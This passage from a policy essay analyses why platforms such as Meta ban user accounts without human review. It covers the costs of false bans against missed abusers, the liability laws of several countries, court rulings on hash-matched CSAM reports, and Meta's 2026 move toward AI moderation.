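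The ratio of 20 may be far too low for a child in immediate danger, but the harm of a false ban also depends on the accusation. Being accused of child abuse is worse than being accused of spamming, and it can lead to a police investigation, as it did for the father whose medical photos Google flagged. A ban protects a child only if it stops the abuser, who may open another account. A report to investigators may help more, though a very low threshold for reporting would send them many reports about innocent people.

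The platform can also lock an account at once and have a person review it, rather than leave it open or ban it permanently. Suppose that a false ban does 95 units of harm, a missed abuser does 1,900, a short lock does 2 to an innocent user, and a review costs the equivalent of 3. If reviewers are always right, locking and reviewing is the best choice whenever the probability that the user is an abuser is between about 0.3% and 97%. So the danger to children justifies a lock on very slight suspicion, but hardly ever a permanent ban that no one has checked.

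Reviewers' mistakes matter more when the harm is grave. If they wrongly clear one abuser in ten, banning without review becomes the better choice once the probability that an account is abusive exceeds about 32%. A platform with the same reviewers that counted only its own losses, 5 for a false ban and 95 for a missed violation, would start banning without review at about 14%, even if it lost nothing by locking an account.

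## What the law makes platforms pay for

The first premise of the liability argument compares what a missed violation costs a platform with what a false ban costs it. Lawmakers and courts influence both costs, since they can fine companies that leave abusers' accounts open and can allow or block lawsuits by falsely banned users. As of December 2026, the penalties for missed violations are large and growing, while banned users in the United States hardly ever win anything. But most of the laws behind these penalties concern posts, and only a few require a platform to close an account.

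Section 230, the American immunity statute, still blocks most civil claims over what users post, even if the platform's staff knew about the post. Besides the gaps for federal crimes and intellectual property, Congress added one in 2018 for certain claims about sex trafficking, in a law called FOSTA. Plaintiffs have also found a way around it by suing over a platform's design or its own public statements. The main rules outside the immunity, in the United States and elsewhere, are these:

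| Law | What makes a platform liable | Maximum penalty | Deadline | Posts or accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report CSAM (18 U.S.C. 2258A) | Knowingly and willfully failing to report material it knows about | $850,000 for a large platform's first failure, $1 million for later ones | As soon as reasonably possible | Neither; it must file a report |
| US copyright law (17 U.S.C. 512) | Responsibility for users' infringement, if it does not qualify for the safe harbor | $150,000 per work if willful | Prompt removal after a notice | Both |
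| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Leaving up an intimate image after a valid request | About $53,000 per violation | 48 hours | Posts |
| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | Collecting data from a child it knows is under 13 without a parent's consent | About $53,000 per violation | None fixed | Accounts, in effect |
| EU Digital Services Act | Breaching its duties on illegal content or on users' rights | 6% of worldwide turnover | Prompt action once it knows | Mostly posts |
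| UK Online Safety Act | Lacking proportionate systems against illegal content and harm to children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Swift removal once it knows | Mostly posts |
| Australia's minimum-age law | Failing to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | A$49.5 million | A continuing duty since 10 December 2025 | Accounts |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care | Failing to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm | 5% of worldwide turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater | 24 hours to respond to complaints | The whole service |
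| India's IT Rules | Leaving up content after an order or certain complaints | Loss of immunity | 3 hours after an order, 2 for intimate images | Posts |

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so under those percentages the maximum fines would be about $20 billion in Britain, $12 billion in the EU and $10 billion in Australia. Actual fines can be far smaller. The European Commission's first fine under the DSA, against X in December 2025, was €120 million. It concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, rather than a failure to remove illegal posts.

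The maximum penalty is also a poor guide to how low a platform should set its threshold for a ban, which depends on how much the expected penalty rises with each abuser the platform misses. British and Australian regulators judge a company's systems, so one more missed account adds almost nothing to the fine unless it causes a scandal. Where American law charges penalties per violation, the total rises with each missed account, but each penalty is small.

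### Child abuse material

An American platform that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and preserve the evidence for a year. It has no duty to search for such material, though most large platforms do. If Congress required them to search, courts might well treat the searches as government searches and require warrants.

The fines for not reporting are trivial for a company of Meta's size, but it could face other penalties. Knowingly distributing CSAM is a federal crime, and Section 230 doesn't protect companies from prosecution for it. Victims may also be able to sue. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), a federal appeals court considered a video that blackmailers had obtained from two 13-year-old boys. One of the boys and his mother complained when it appeared on Twitter, and Twitter replied that it had found no violation. The video stayed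 up for nine days. The court dismissed most of the claims under Section 230 but let the plaintiffs pursue one for negligence, because Twitter had allegedly failed to report the video promptly once it knew about it. Such a rule makes it legally risky for a company to know about this material, which can affect whether it wants people to review doubtful cases at all.

A false report costs the company almost nothing, since federal law protects platforms from claims over their reports except in cases of misconduct such as actual malice. This should lead platforms to report too much, and some evidence suggests that it does. Investigators testified in a 2026 civil trial against Meta that AI systems were flooding law enforcement with false reports, according to CBS News Philadelphia's *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned*. These investigators handle the reports themselves,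 but they were witnesses in a case against the company.

The reporting law does not require the platform to ban anyone. A company can report a user, preserve the evidence and leave the account suspended until someone has checked the file. It has good reasons to close a real offender's account, since he may offend again and a jury would hold it against the company if it had reported him and let him carry on. But Meta does more than the law requires when it permanently bans a gym owner for child exploitation before anyone has checked the file.

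### Copyright and intimate images

Copyright law calls for closing some accounts. Under the safe harbor that Congress created in 1998, a platform does not owe damages for users' infringement if it meets certain conditions. These include removing infringing files when rights holders complain and reasonably applying a policy of terminating "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances. Congress did not define "repeat infringer" or say how many complaints are enough. A platform may lose the safe harbor if it bans too few people, but it does not lose it by banning too many.

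The US Supreme Court greatly reduced the risk of liability for users' copyright infringement when it decided *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), Sony and other music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 infringement notices through a monitoring firm. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury had awarded them $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works.

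The Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement. A company is now liable for contributory infringement only if it encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) explains. Continuing to serve particular customers it knows are infringing is no longer enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but argued that the Court should have kept broader forms of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

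Social platforms have gained less from this ruling than internet providers. They store and display the files, and they may still face vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. An appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability, but a platform that sells advertising next to pirated videos would have a harder time defending itself. Such a platform still has reason to keep its repeat-infringer policy, though it now risks less by giving a doubtful case another chance.

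The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule. The person who posted a picture cannot sue a platform for removing it in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The Act also gives that person no right to contest the request, so a false report has a good chance of getting a picture removed.

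A platform that removes the picture in time has done what the Act requires and need not act against the account. The Act could still contribute indirectly to a false ban if the platform gives the user a strike for a picture it removed in a hurry. But the platform decides whether to give a strike, and it could wait until someone has reviewed the removal.

### The 2026 trials over children

The largest American penalties of 2026 came from cases that avoided Section 230. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as Kaley said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March, the jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The judge had ruled that Section 230 did not automatically protect the companies from claims about product design, such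 as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to Thubron's *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial, finds Meta liable*. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and by July Meta had appealed.

Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but Thubron, in *Meta settles a lawsuit that said it addicted students*, counts more than 3,300 similar claims pending in California's courts and another 2,400 in federal court.

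The Los Angeles case gives platforms a reason to close the accounts of children, who might otherwise sue them one day, and possibly of adults whom their software misclassifies as children. Stricter bans for rule-breakers would not have helped Meta in that case, because Kaley had not complained that the company left an abuser's account open.

New Mexico's case against Meta is closer to the liability argument, because it was partly about predators. In March a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that the platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to help remedy the harm, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal both decisions.

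The judge's order requires Meta to close the accounts of children under 13 and erase the personal data it gathered through them (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). The judge held that the federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering stricter age verification (KANW, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*), so Meta can largely decide for itself how to recognise children's accounts. The order also requires "enhanced review of child sexual abuse reports" (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). This could lead to more human checking and fewer mistakes, depending on what it means in practice.

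In October, another judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum in a second New Mexico case. The penalty was $25 billion, or about $580 for each of the more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law that a jury had found. Most of the case was about Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that harvested Facebook users' data, but the state also argued that Facebook had let misinformation and violent content spread while telling the public otherwise (Boston 25 News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion and is expected to appeal. A company can reduce this kind of risk by removing more content or by promising the public less about what it removes.

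### A settlement that counts closed accounts

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had accused Meta of designing addictive apps, hiding the risks and collecting data from children under 13, which Meta denies. Meta will pay the states over ten years, at an annual cost of under 1% of its revenue, so the settlement's terms about accounts may matter more than the money.

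Under the agreement, Meta must estimate the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states. Users it judges to be 13 to 17 get restricted teen accounts, and those it judges to be under 13 lose their accounts, according to an analysis by the EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes age checks. Within two years, Meta's own methods may mistake at most 5% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17 for adults. The agreement calls this the false positive rate, although someone counting wrongly restricted users would call it the rate of missed cases.

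The court judgment reflects the asymmetry in the liability argument, because it sets a numerical limit on mistaking minors for adults but not on mistaking adults for minors. For adults treated as minors, Meta only has to offer an appeal, decide it in a timely manner and give the user a reason.

The Meta settlement comes close to setting a quota for enforcement against users under 13. Meta must try to build a model that predicts which users are under 13. It then sets itself a "reasonably achievable" second-year enforcement target, uses the model on all accounts to help meet it, and explains any shortfall to an independent auditor, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Each year Meta certifies how many under-13 accounts it has acted against, and the auditor checks how it recorded and added up the removals. Checking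 the count doesn't establish that each user was actually under 13. Meta must also use its best efforts to keep the model's false positive rate as low as that of the best commercial method, which is a weaker obligation than a cap on the rate.

A simple calculation shows why this could lead teenagers to lose their accounts. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, quotes a Roblox executive as saying that the gaming site's face scans estimate young people's ages to within one or two years. Suppose the errors in Meta's model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. This figure is invented, since Meta's model relies on different clues, such as birthday posts and friends.

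| Meta closes accounts with an estimated age below | Share of users aged 12½ it catches | Share of users aged 14½ it wrongly bans |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 63% | 16% |
| 15 | 95% | 63% |

With a cut-off of 13, the model misses more than a third of the 12½-year-olds. To catch nearly all of them, Meta would have to ban most of the 14½-year-olds too, unless it asked for better evidence first. Many 14-year-olds have no identity document to send with an appeal.

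When Meta removes the account of a child under 13, it must also check the child's friends, which Knauth and Jones describe as a search of friend networks to find and eliminate more accounts. This makes sense when the child really is 11 and has mostly 11-year-old friends, but when Meta wrongly bans a 14-year-old, it checks friends who are mostly 14 and look just as young to the software.

### Europe, Australia and India

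Under the DSA, a platform is not liable for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts promptly once it does. It has no general duty to monitor. A complaint gives the platform knowledge only if a careful company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. An unsupported complaint therefore does not by itself make the platform liable, which weakens the incentive Chief Judge Wilkinson described in *Zeran* to remove content simply because someone complained.

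The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intentions. This rule does not require a permanent ban without warning, though one may be lawful under the platform's own terms. In Europe, a false ban can also expose a platform to the 6% fine if it ignores the user's rights to reasons and an appeal.

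British law allows platforms to act without proof of an offence. Under the Online Safety Act, a company must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone committed an offence and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. Ofcom, the regulator, issues codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the corresponding duties. Its code on illegal content recommends removing accounts that appear to belong to banned terrorist organisations, and in June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms also ban people who share CSAM. But the Act also requires companies to consider freedom of expression and let users complain about bans. It contains a further duty for the largest services to ban people only as their terms allow, which does not help users if those terms are very broad.

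Since December 2025, Australia's minimum-age law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The law applies even if a parent consents, and it covers existing accounts, as Engadget's *Australia introduces a bill that would ban children under 16* explained in 2024 when the government presented the plan. Adults wrongly flagged as under 16 can prove their age, and platforms may not accept a government ID as the only proof. A platform that takes reasonable steps does not breach the law just because it misses a few children. However, the law penalizes platforms for doing too little and has no equivalent penalty for closing adults' accounts.

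On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which takes effect a year later. It applies to games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social platforms, and the harms it covers include child sexual exploitation, explicit threats of violence and encouragement of terrorism (Goel, 2026, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*). The original bill capped fines at A$109 million, but the Greens persuaded the government to add a maximum fine of 5% of turnover. Companies will have 24 hours instead of 48 to respond to complaints (Biometric Update, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*).

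Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that industry groups warned platforms would become heavy-handed to avoid punishment. WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* quotes the American ambassador's prediction that vague definitions and large fines would push companies "to censor lawful speech". The groups and the ambassador both have an interest in weaker regulation, and nobody can check their prediction before the law takes effect. It is plausible where the law is vague, as in the category of content that "glorifies crime", which could include a fair amount of rap music. The law also lets Australians sue platforms, but only for breaching the duty of care, so it will probably help people harmed by posts more than people who lost accounts.

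India has the shortest deadlines. Since February 2026, a platform has had three hours, down from 36, to remove content after a court or government order, and two hours, down from 24, after a complaint about an intimate image. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its immunity and become liable for the content under any other law. Germany's earlier NetzDG gave platforms 24 hours in obvious cases.

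A platform can meet a three-hour deadline only with staff on duty around the clock or with software that removes posts automatically. Either way, it does not have to decide within three hours whether the user deserves a ban. Short deadlines lead to bans only when the platform counts a hasty removal as a strike against the user, or bans the user to avoid another urgent order about the same person.

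### Why banned users seldom win in American courts

A user who sues over a false ban in the United States faces three main obstacles, and Meghan Murphy's case shows two of them. Twitter permanently banned Murphy, a Canadian writer, in 2018 over posts about transgender women. She did not deny writing the posts, but argued that Twitter had changed its hateful conduct rule without the notice it had promised and had applied the new version to old posts.

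In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court ruled against Meghan Murphy, who had sued Twitter for banning her. The court held that Section 230 protected Twitter because deciding whose posts to carry is part of a publisher's work. American courts often apply the immunity this way, and when they do, the company does not have to show that it acted in good faith. The court also found that Murphy had no contract claim, because Twitter's terms allowed it to suspend an account at any time, for any reason or none. The same reasoning would apply to a user banned by mistake, since neither ground depends on whether the user broke a rule.

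The third obstacle is the First Amendment. It restricts only the government, so a private company cannot violate it by banning someone. It also protects the company's choices about what to publish. Florida and Texas both passed laws in 2021 to limit bans and removals, and Florida's set fines of $250,000 a day for banning a candidate for statewide office. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent disputes over both laws back to lower courts, but a majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts is protected expression. A law that made platforms pay for false bans would have to be consistent with this reasoning.

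A federal appeals court held in *Calise v. Meta* (2024) that Section 230 does not block a claim that a platform broke a specific promise it made. That case was about fraudulent advertisements, and a banned user would still need to find such a promise in the platform's terms. Even a user who won might get little, because Meta's terms limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid it in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. If one in a hundred wrongly banned users sued and won $100, Meta would pay an average of $1 in damages per false ban, plus its own legal fees.

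A user falsely accused of child exploitation would have trouble suing for libel, because libel requires the company to have told somebody else, and Meta normally sends the accusation only to the user. If Meta also told the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the legal protection for such reports applies.

Powerful users can do better than ordinary ones. In 2022, a federal judge dismissed Donald Trump's suit over his 2021 Twitter ban. After he won the 2024 election, X settled that suit for about $10 million, and Meta and YouTube settled similar ones for $25 million and $24.5 million, although his legal arguments were not much stronger than before. Banning a future president may be expensive for a company, but that doesn't help ordinary users who are banned.

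CBS News Philadelphia reported that the teacher, Eric Cunningham, complained to his state's attorney general, and that nearly 60,000 people had signed a petition against Meta's bans. It mentioned no lawsuit. The Massachusetts attorney general has seen more complaints about lockouts, but the office now tells users by letter that it "cannot help you recover your account" and passes on tips from Meta (Boston 25 News' *Back in Business*). Joe Thomas, the countertop seller whose AI agent helped him sue Meta, is suing only for himself. Users bringing a class action would have to show that thousands of bans raise the same legal question, which is difficult if every account had a different history and Meta does not disclose what triggered the bans.

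The most prominent collective case of 2026 is in the Netherlands, where a coalition of digital rights groups and LGBTQ organisations took legal action against Meta over deleted accounts. The coalition relies on the DSA, European privacy law and Dutch anti-discrimination law, according to GCN's *Digital rights groups and queer organisations take legal action against Meta*. An American court would not apply any of these laws.

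### Which bans the law can explain

An ordinary false ban costs a platform little in American courts, so the asymmetry between false bans and missed violations there depends almost entirely on how much a missed violation costs. That amount varies with the ground for the ban.

| Ground for a ban | Legal cost of a missed violation in the US | Does a law or court order call for closing the account? |
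|---|---|---|
| User appears to be under age | High for Meta since 2026 | Yes, in the US settlement and the New Mexico order; Australia requires reasonable steps |
| CSAM | High if the company knew, otherwise uncertain | Not in the US |
| Repeated copyright infringement | Moderate, and lower since *Cox* | Yes, as a condition of the safe harbor |
| Intimate images | Moderate, if someone made a valid request | No |
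| Spam and fake accounts | Low | No |
| Lawful nudity, insults and similar breaches of a platform's own rules | Close to zero | No |

The asymmetry is strongest for accounts that seem to belong to children, which platforms are also legally required to close. In its 2025–2026 session, the California Legislature considered a bill, AB 1709, that would go further and make platforms delete the accounts of users under 16. These age-based closures differ from the bans over alleged child exploitation that appear in so many complaints, but they will probably also produce many false bans.

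The law gives platforms a strong reason to detect and report CSAM, and a weaker reason to ban the accounts involved. The law alone does not explain why a company makes a ban permanent before a person has reviewed it. Liability might still be the reason if the company fears how a jury would view any account it left open, and the New Mexico verdict makes that fear reasonable. But many of the disputed bans at Meta date from 2025, before that verdict.

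The law explains very little about why platforms ban spam and fake accounts. In the first half of 2025, about 94% of the accounts Meta closed on Facebook and Instagram in the EU fell under its Account Integrity policy. No law in the table makes a platform pay for each spammer it misses, but Meta would have to remove spammers anyway, because users and advertisers would leave a platform full of them.

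## Human review: why platforms drop it and whether it corrects mistakes

Fear of liability is only one of several possible reasons why platforms ban users before anyone has looked at the case, and some of the others have nothing to do with the law.

### What counts as human review

Several arrangements that a company might call human review don't let a person both see the evidence and reverse the outcome.

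A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each case gets through about 2,500 in a seven-hour shift. Whether such a quick look counts as real review depends on the evidence needed to decide the case. A reviewer can see in ten seconds that a picture shows a chessboard, so that would have been enough time to review Discord's grids. Finding out whether a hacker posted the picture takes longer, because the reviewer has to check the login history.

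A reviewer who sees just the software's verdict, such as a category and a score of 0.98, can only confirm that the score is above the threshold, which the software has already done. A company may have a good reason to hide the picture from reviewers, such as to spare them from seeing it, but then nobody checks whether the software was right.

Some reviewers check a sample of the software's past decisions. By checking one ban in a thousand, they may discover that the software mistakes grids for abuse, and the company can then fix the fault and restore every account it affected. This is valuable quality control, but users outside the sample have had no review. A user has also had no review if the employee handling their appeal agrees that the ban was wrong but can neither lift it nor pass the case to someone who can.

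Hash matching is a harder case, because a person may have examined an identical file in someone else's account years earlier. At Google, trained employees look at each image before its hash goes on the list. Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, reasoned that the computer only saves one person the trouble of confirming what another has already concluded. His reasoning fairly describes how the picture is reviewed, but the earlier reviewer did not review the ban. That reviewer knew nothing about the second account and could not have noticed if a hacker had uploaded the file.

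### Volume, wages and harm to moderators

Twitter users posted 375 million public tweets on 21 September 2022, the day audited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Reading them all at ten seconds each would have taken about 150,000 reviewers, so software has to screen posts first. There are far fewer bans than posts, so volume doesn't explain why nobody reviews an account before the platform closes it, except perhaps for spam and fake accounts.

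Human reviewers are also expensive. Meta has long depended on tens of thousands of contract workers in countries such as India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that replacing human moderation with AI should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says the software does better work.

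Reviewing bans would use up little of that saving. Former moderators in Kenya said they earned $1.50 an hour, according to *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting. A ten-minute review costs 25 cents at that wage and $3.33 at $20 an hour. Even at the higher wage, Meta would have spent about $30 million on ten-minute reviews of all 8.9 million EU accounts it closed in half a year on grounds other than Account Integrity.

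The Kenyan moderators also described post-traumatic stress disorder from watching violent footage at work. This may be the best reason to use software, and Meta (2026) lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks it wants to hand over. But it doesn't justify skipping review when the software suspects that an account belongs to a bot. With child abuse material, protecting reviewers does conflict with preventing false bans, because reviewers can't know in advance which pictures are harmless, so some employees must look at real abuse.

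Software is also faster. In one of Meta's early tests, AI stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta says that each of these alone would have looked harmless to a reviewer. A thief could do a lot of damage while the case waited for a reviewer, so it makes sense for software to lock such an account immediately, though making the lock permanent is much less urgent.

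Privacy is a weaker reason to skip human review than it seems. When Snapchat's software matched a 16-second video in the account of Michael Gasper, a Wisconsin man, nobody at the company watched it. Neither did anyone at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes such reports to the police. The first person to view it worked for the state's justice department, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw. Skipping review at the company only moved the viewing to the government, which a user whose family video was wrongly matched would be unlikely to prefer.

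### When looking creates legal risk

American platforms must report child abuse material they know about but do not have to search for it, so the law could give a company a reason not to look. Once an employee opens a doubtful file, the company knows what is in it, and in *United States v. Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) read the duty to report as covering even debatable material.

This is a good explanation of why a company might not search, but a poor one of why it would ban people without review. By the time a platform bans someone for child abuse material, its software has identified a file. Google has reported files that none of its employees had opened, and judges have described those reports as required by federal law. The judges did not have to decide whether a software match counts as knowledge. Still, a company that closed an account because of a file would have trouble convincing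 a jury that it didn't know about the file.

If a reviewer wrongly clears an account, the victim's lawyers can show that an employee saw the file and left it up. Twitter created such evidence in the *Doe* case by telling a victim's family that it had found no violation. Upholding a ban doesn't carry this legal risk. The knowledge rules therefore give a company only a limited reason to skip reviewing a ban, but they give its reviewers a good reason to uphold the ban when in doubt.

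The rules may matter more for accounts that are only suspected by the software. A score of 0.6 on a new picture may not count as knowledge, and a company that never looks at such pictures may avoid the duty to report them, which leads to missed abusers rather than false bans.

When deadlines are short, a platform that waits for a reviewer risks a penalty. But the deadlines in India and in the TAKE IT DOWN Act apply to posts, not accounts, so platforms still have time to review a ban.

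The American reporting law sets no fixed deadline. In the *Lowers* case, a user uploaded 156 files to Google Drive on 20 September 2019, and Google's software matched all of them. Google's staff opened 31, and the company sent its report on 23 September. A sheriff's office in Virginia later left the report unread for more than five months. Google could have spent another day opening the other 125 files without noticeably delaying the investigation.

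### When police need a warrant

Some American courts have given platforms a legal reason to keep people involved in review. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat the search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did.

Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits of this rule, which lawyers call the private search doctrine. In *Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company found white powder in a damaged package, and the Court held that a federal agent could inspect it without a warrant. In *Walter* (1980), a private party had read the labels on some films without watching them, and the Court held that government agents needed a warrant to watch them. Judges disagree about whether a hash match is more like finding the powder or reading the label.

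In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that Google employees had already classified and labeled. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments, but an investigator in San Diego did, without a warrant. Judge Berzon wrote that by looking, he learned important details that the label did not give, and that Google's earlier examination of other people's copies did not reduce Wilson's right to privacy. The court vacated Wilson's conviction.

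Newsom reached the opposite conclusion in *Brillhart*. He argued that software computes a hash from the whole content of a file, so a match identifies the content rather than describing it as a label does. In his view, police who open the file learn nothing important that the company hadn't already established.

| Court | Case | Do police need a warrant for a matched file that no employee opened? |
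|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (January 2026) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | No |

All seven Wisconsin justices ruled against Gasper, but only five relied on the private search doctrine, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to take his case, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists his petition for the justices' conference of 28 September.

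Newsom's argument depends on exact hashes. He cites an estimate that the chance of two different files sharing a hash is less than one in a billion. In *Lowers*, however, Google described a system that finds "exact or very similar" images, and Thacker noted that nobody had shown how often it matched different images. Having a person check the image is almost redundant when matching is exact, but it is the main protection against mistakes like Discord's when matching is looser.

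A platform has less to lose from these rulings than the police do. Where courts follow *Wilson*, investigators need a warrant before they open the file, and they can cite the match when they apply for one, as Wallentine's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* advises police officers to do. Nico Lowers's conviction stood even though the search was unlawful, partly because he later consented to other searches and confessed. The company pays nothing if a prosecution fails. Its main incentive is to send useful reports, or to avoid criticism for sending useless ones.

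Some companies evidently find that incentive strong enough. In the *Brillhart* case, Yahoo's policy was to have a person view every file before reporting it, and its staff viewed 241 images and videos. Google had people confirm three of its four files. An employee who opens a file for the police could also decide whether to close the account, with little extra work.

### Are unreviewed tips from Meta useless?

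In 2026, investigators testified against Meta that AI systems were flooding them with false reports. Their testimony supports the complaint that many of Meta's tips were of little use, but it is weaker evidence that the lack of human review was the cause. A law that covers debatable material and protects companies that report too much would produce many useless tips even if an employee had opened every file.

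Police can also be slow to act on a tip about a real crime if they need a warrant to open the file. Human review would help with both this delay and false tips. Google records in its reports whether an employee viewed each file. If Meta does too, NCMEC and the police could compare how often reviewed and unreviewed tips were false.

### Meta hands more decisions to AI

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. One of those vendors is Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals of account bans and reports to law enforcement.

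A "key role" could mean very little, since people would arguably still play one if software rejected most appeals under instructions they wrote. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), Meta makes a firmer promise in its Transparency Center that human experts will make the final decision on these appeals.

Meta was already using large language models for roughly half of its human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report. It planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. In late May 2026, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, a Vietnamese report. Those laid off included people who judged accounts and handled appeals, according to The Next Web.

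In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that layoffs had reduced some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. One said they had tried to raise a problem with a team and found that the team no longer existed. The same employee said Meta was dropping both low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled complex cases. These employees spoke anonymously, and people in shrinking departments have reasons to criticise the cuts, but they are also among the few who can see the effects.

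Meta could have made all these cuts and still kept enough people to decide every appeal against a ban, and individual cases don't show whether it did. Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta banned her in March for fraud without naming a post, according to Notebookcheck. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out any further review. The Next Web calls this an automated rejection, but the delay fits a brief human review equally well. Meta could settle this by publishing how many such appeals people decided and how long they spent on them.

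The organisation Repro Uncensored has recorded a sharp rise in restrictions. According to Infobae, it recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, nearly five times the monthly rate of 2025. Some reports exaggerate the rise. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) compares 210 account takedowns on Meta in 2025 with 657 in the first half of 2026, but Infobae reports that the 657 were incidents on all platforms. Some of the rise may come from growing awareness of the organisation, and the count doesn't show which restrictions were wrong. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented response, and it is unclear how many of those came from people.

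### Does Meta's AI make fewer mistakes than its staff?

Meta has responded to critics by saying that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. A spokesman gave these figures in July 2026, and the company repeated them in November. The figures come from internal tests, and Infobae found no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

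The improvement, if real, is modest. If reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the new tools would make 87, or 13% fewer. If Meta used the tools to make 15% more decisions than its reviewers did, the total number of mistakes would be about the same. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts wrong removals in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Those totals include mistakes by software, so the 13% may not apply to all of them. Even if it did, about 46 million wrong removals would remain.

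An outsider checking the claim would first need to know who decided which answers were correct. Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. If the test treated such decisions as correct, the software could hardly score higher than the reviewers, so Meta presumably used a higher standard, such as a panel of experts. Meta should publish how often those experts agreed with one another. If they disagreed on one case in five, a 13% difference could easily depend on which experts were on the panel.

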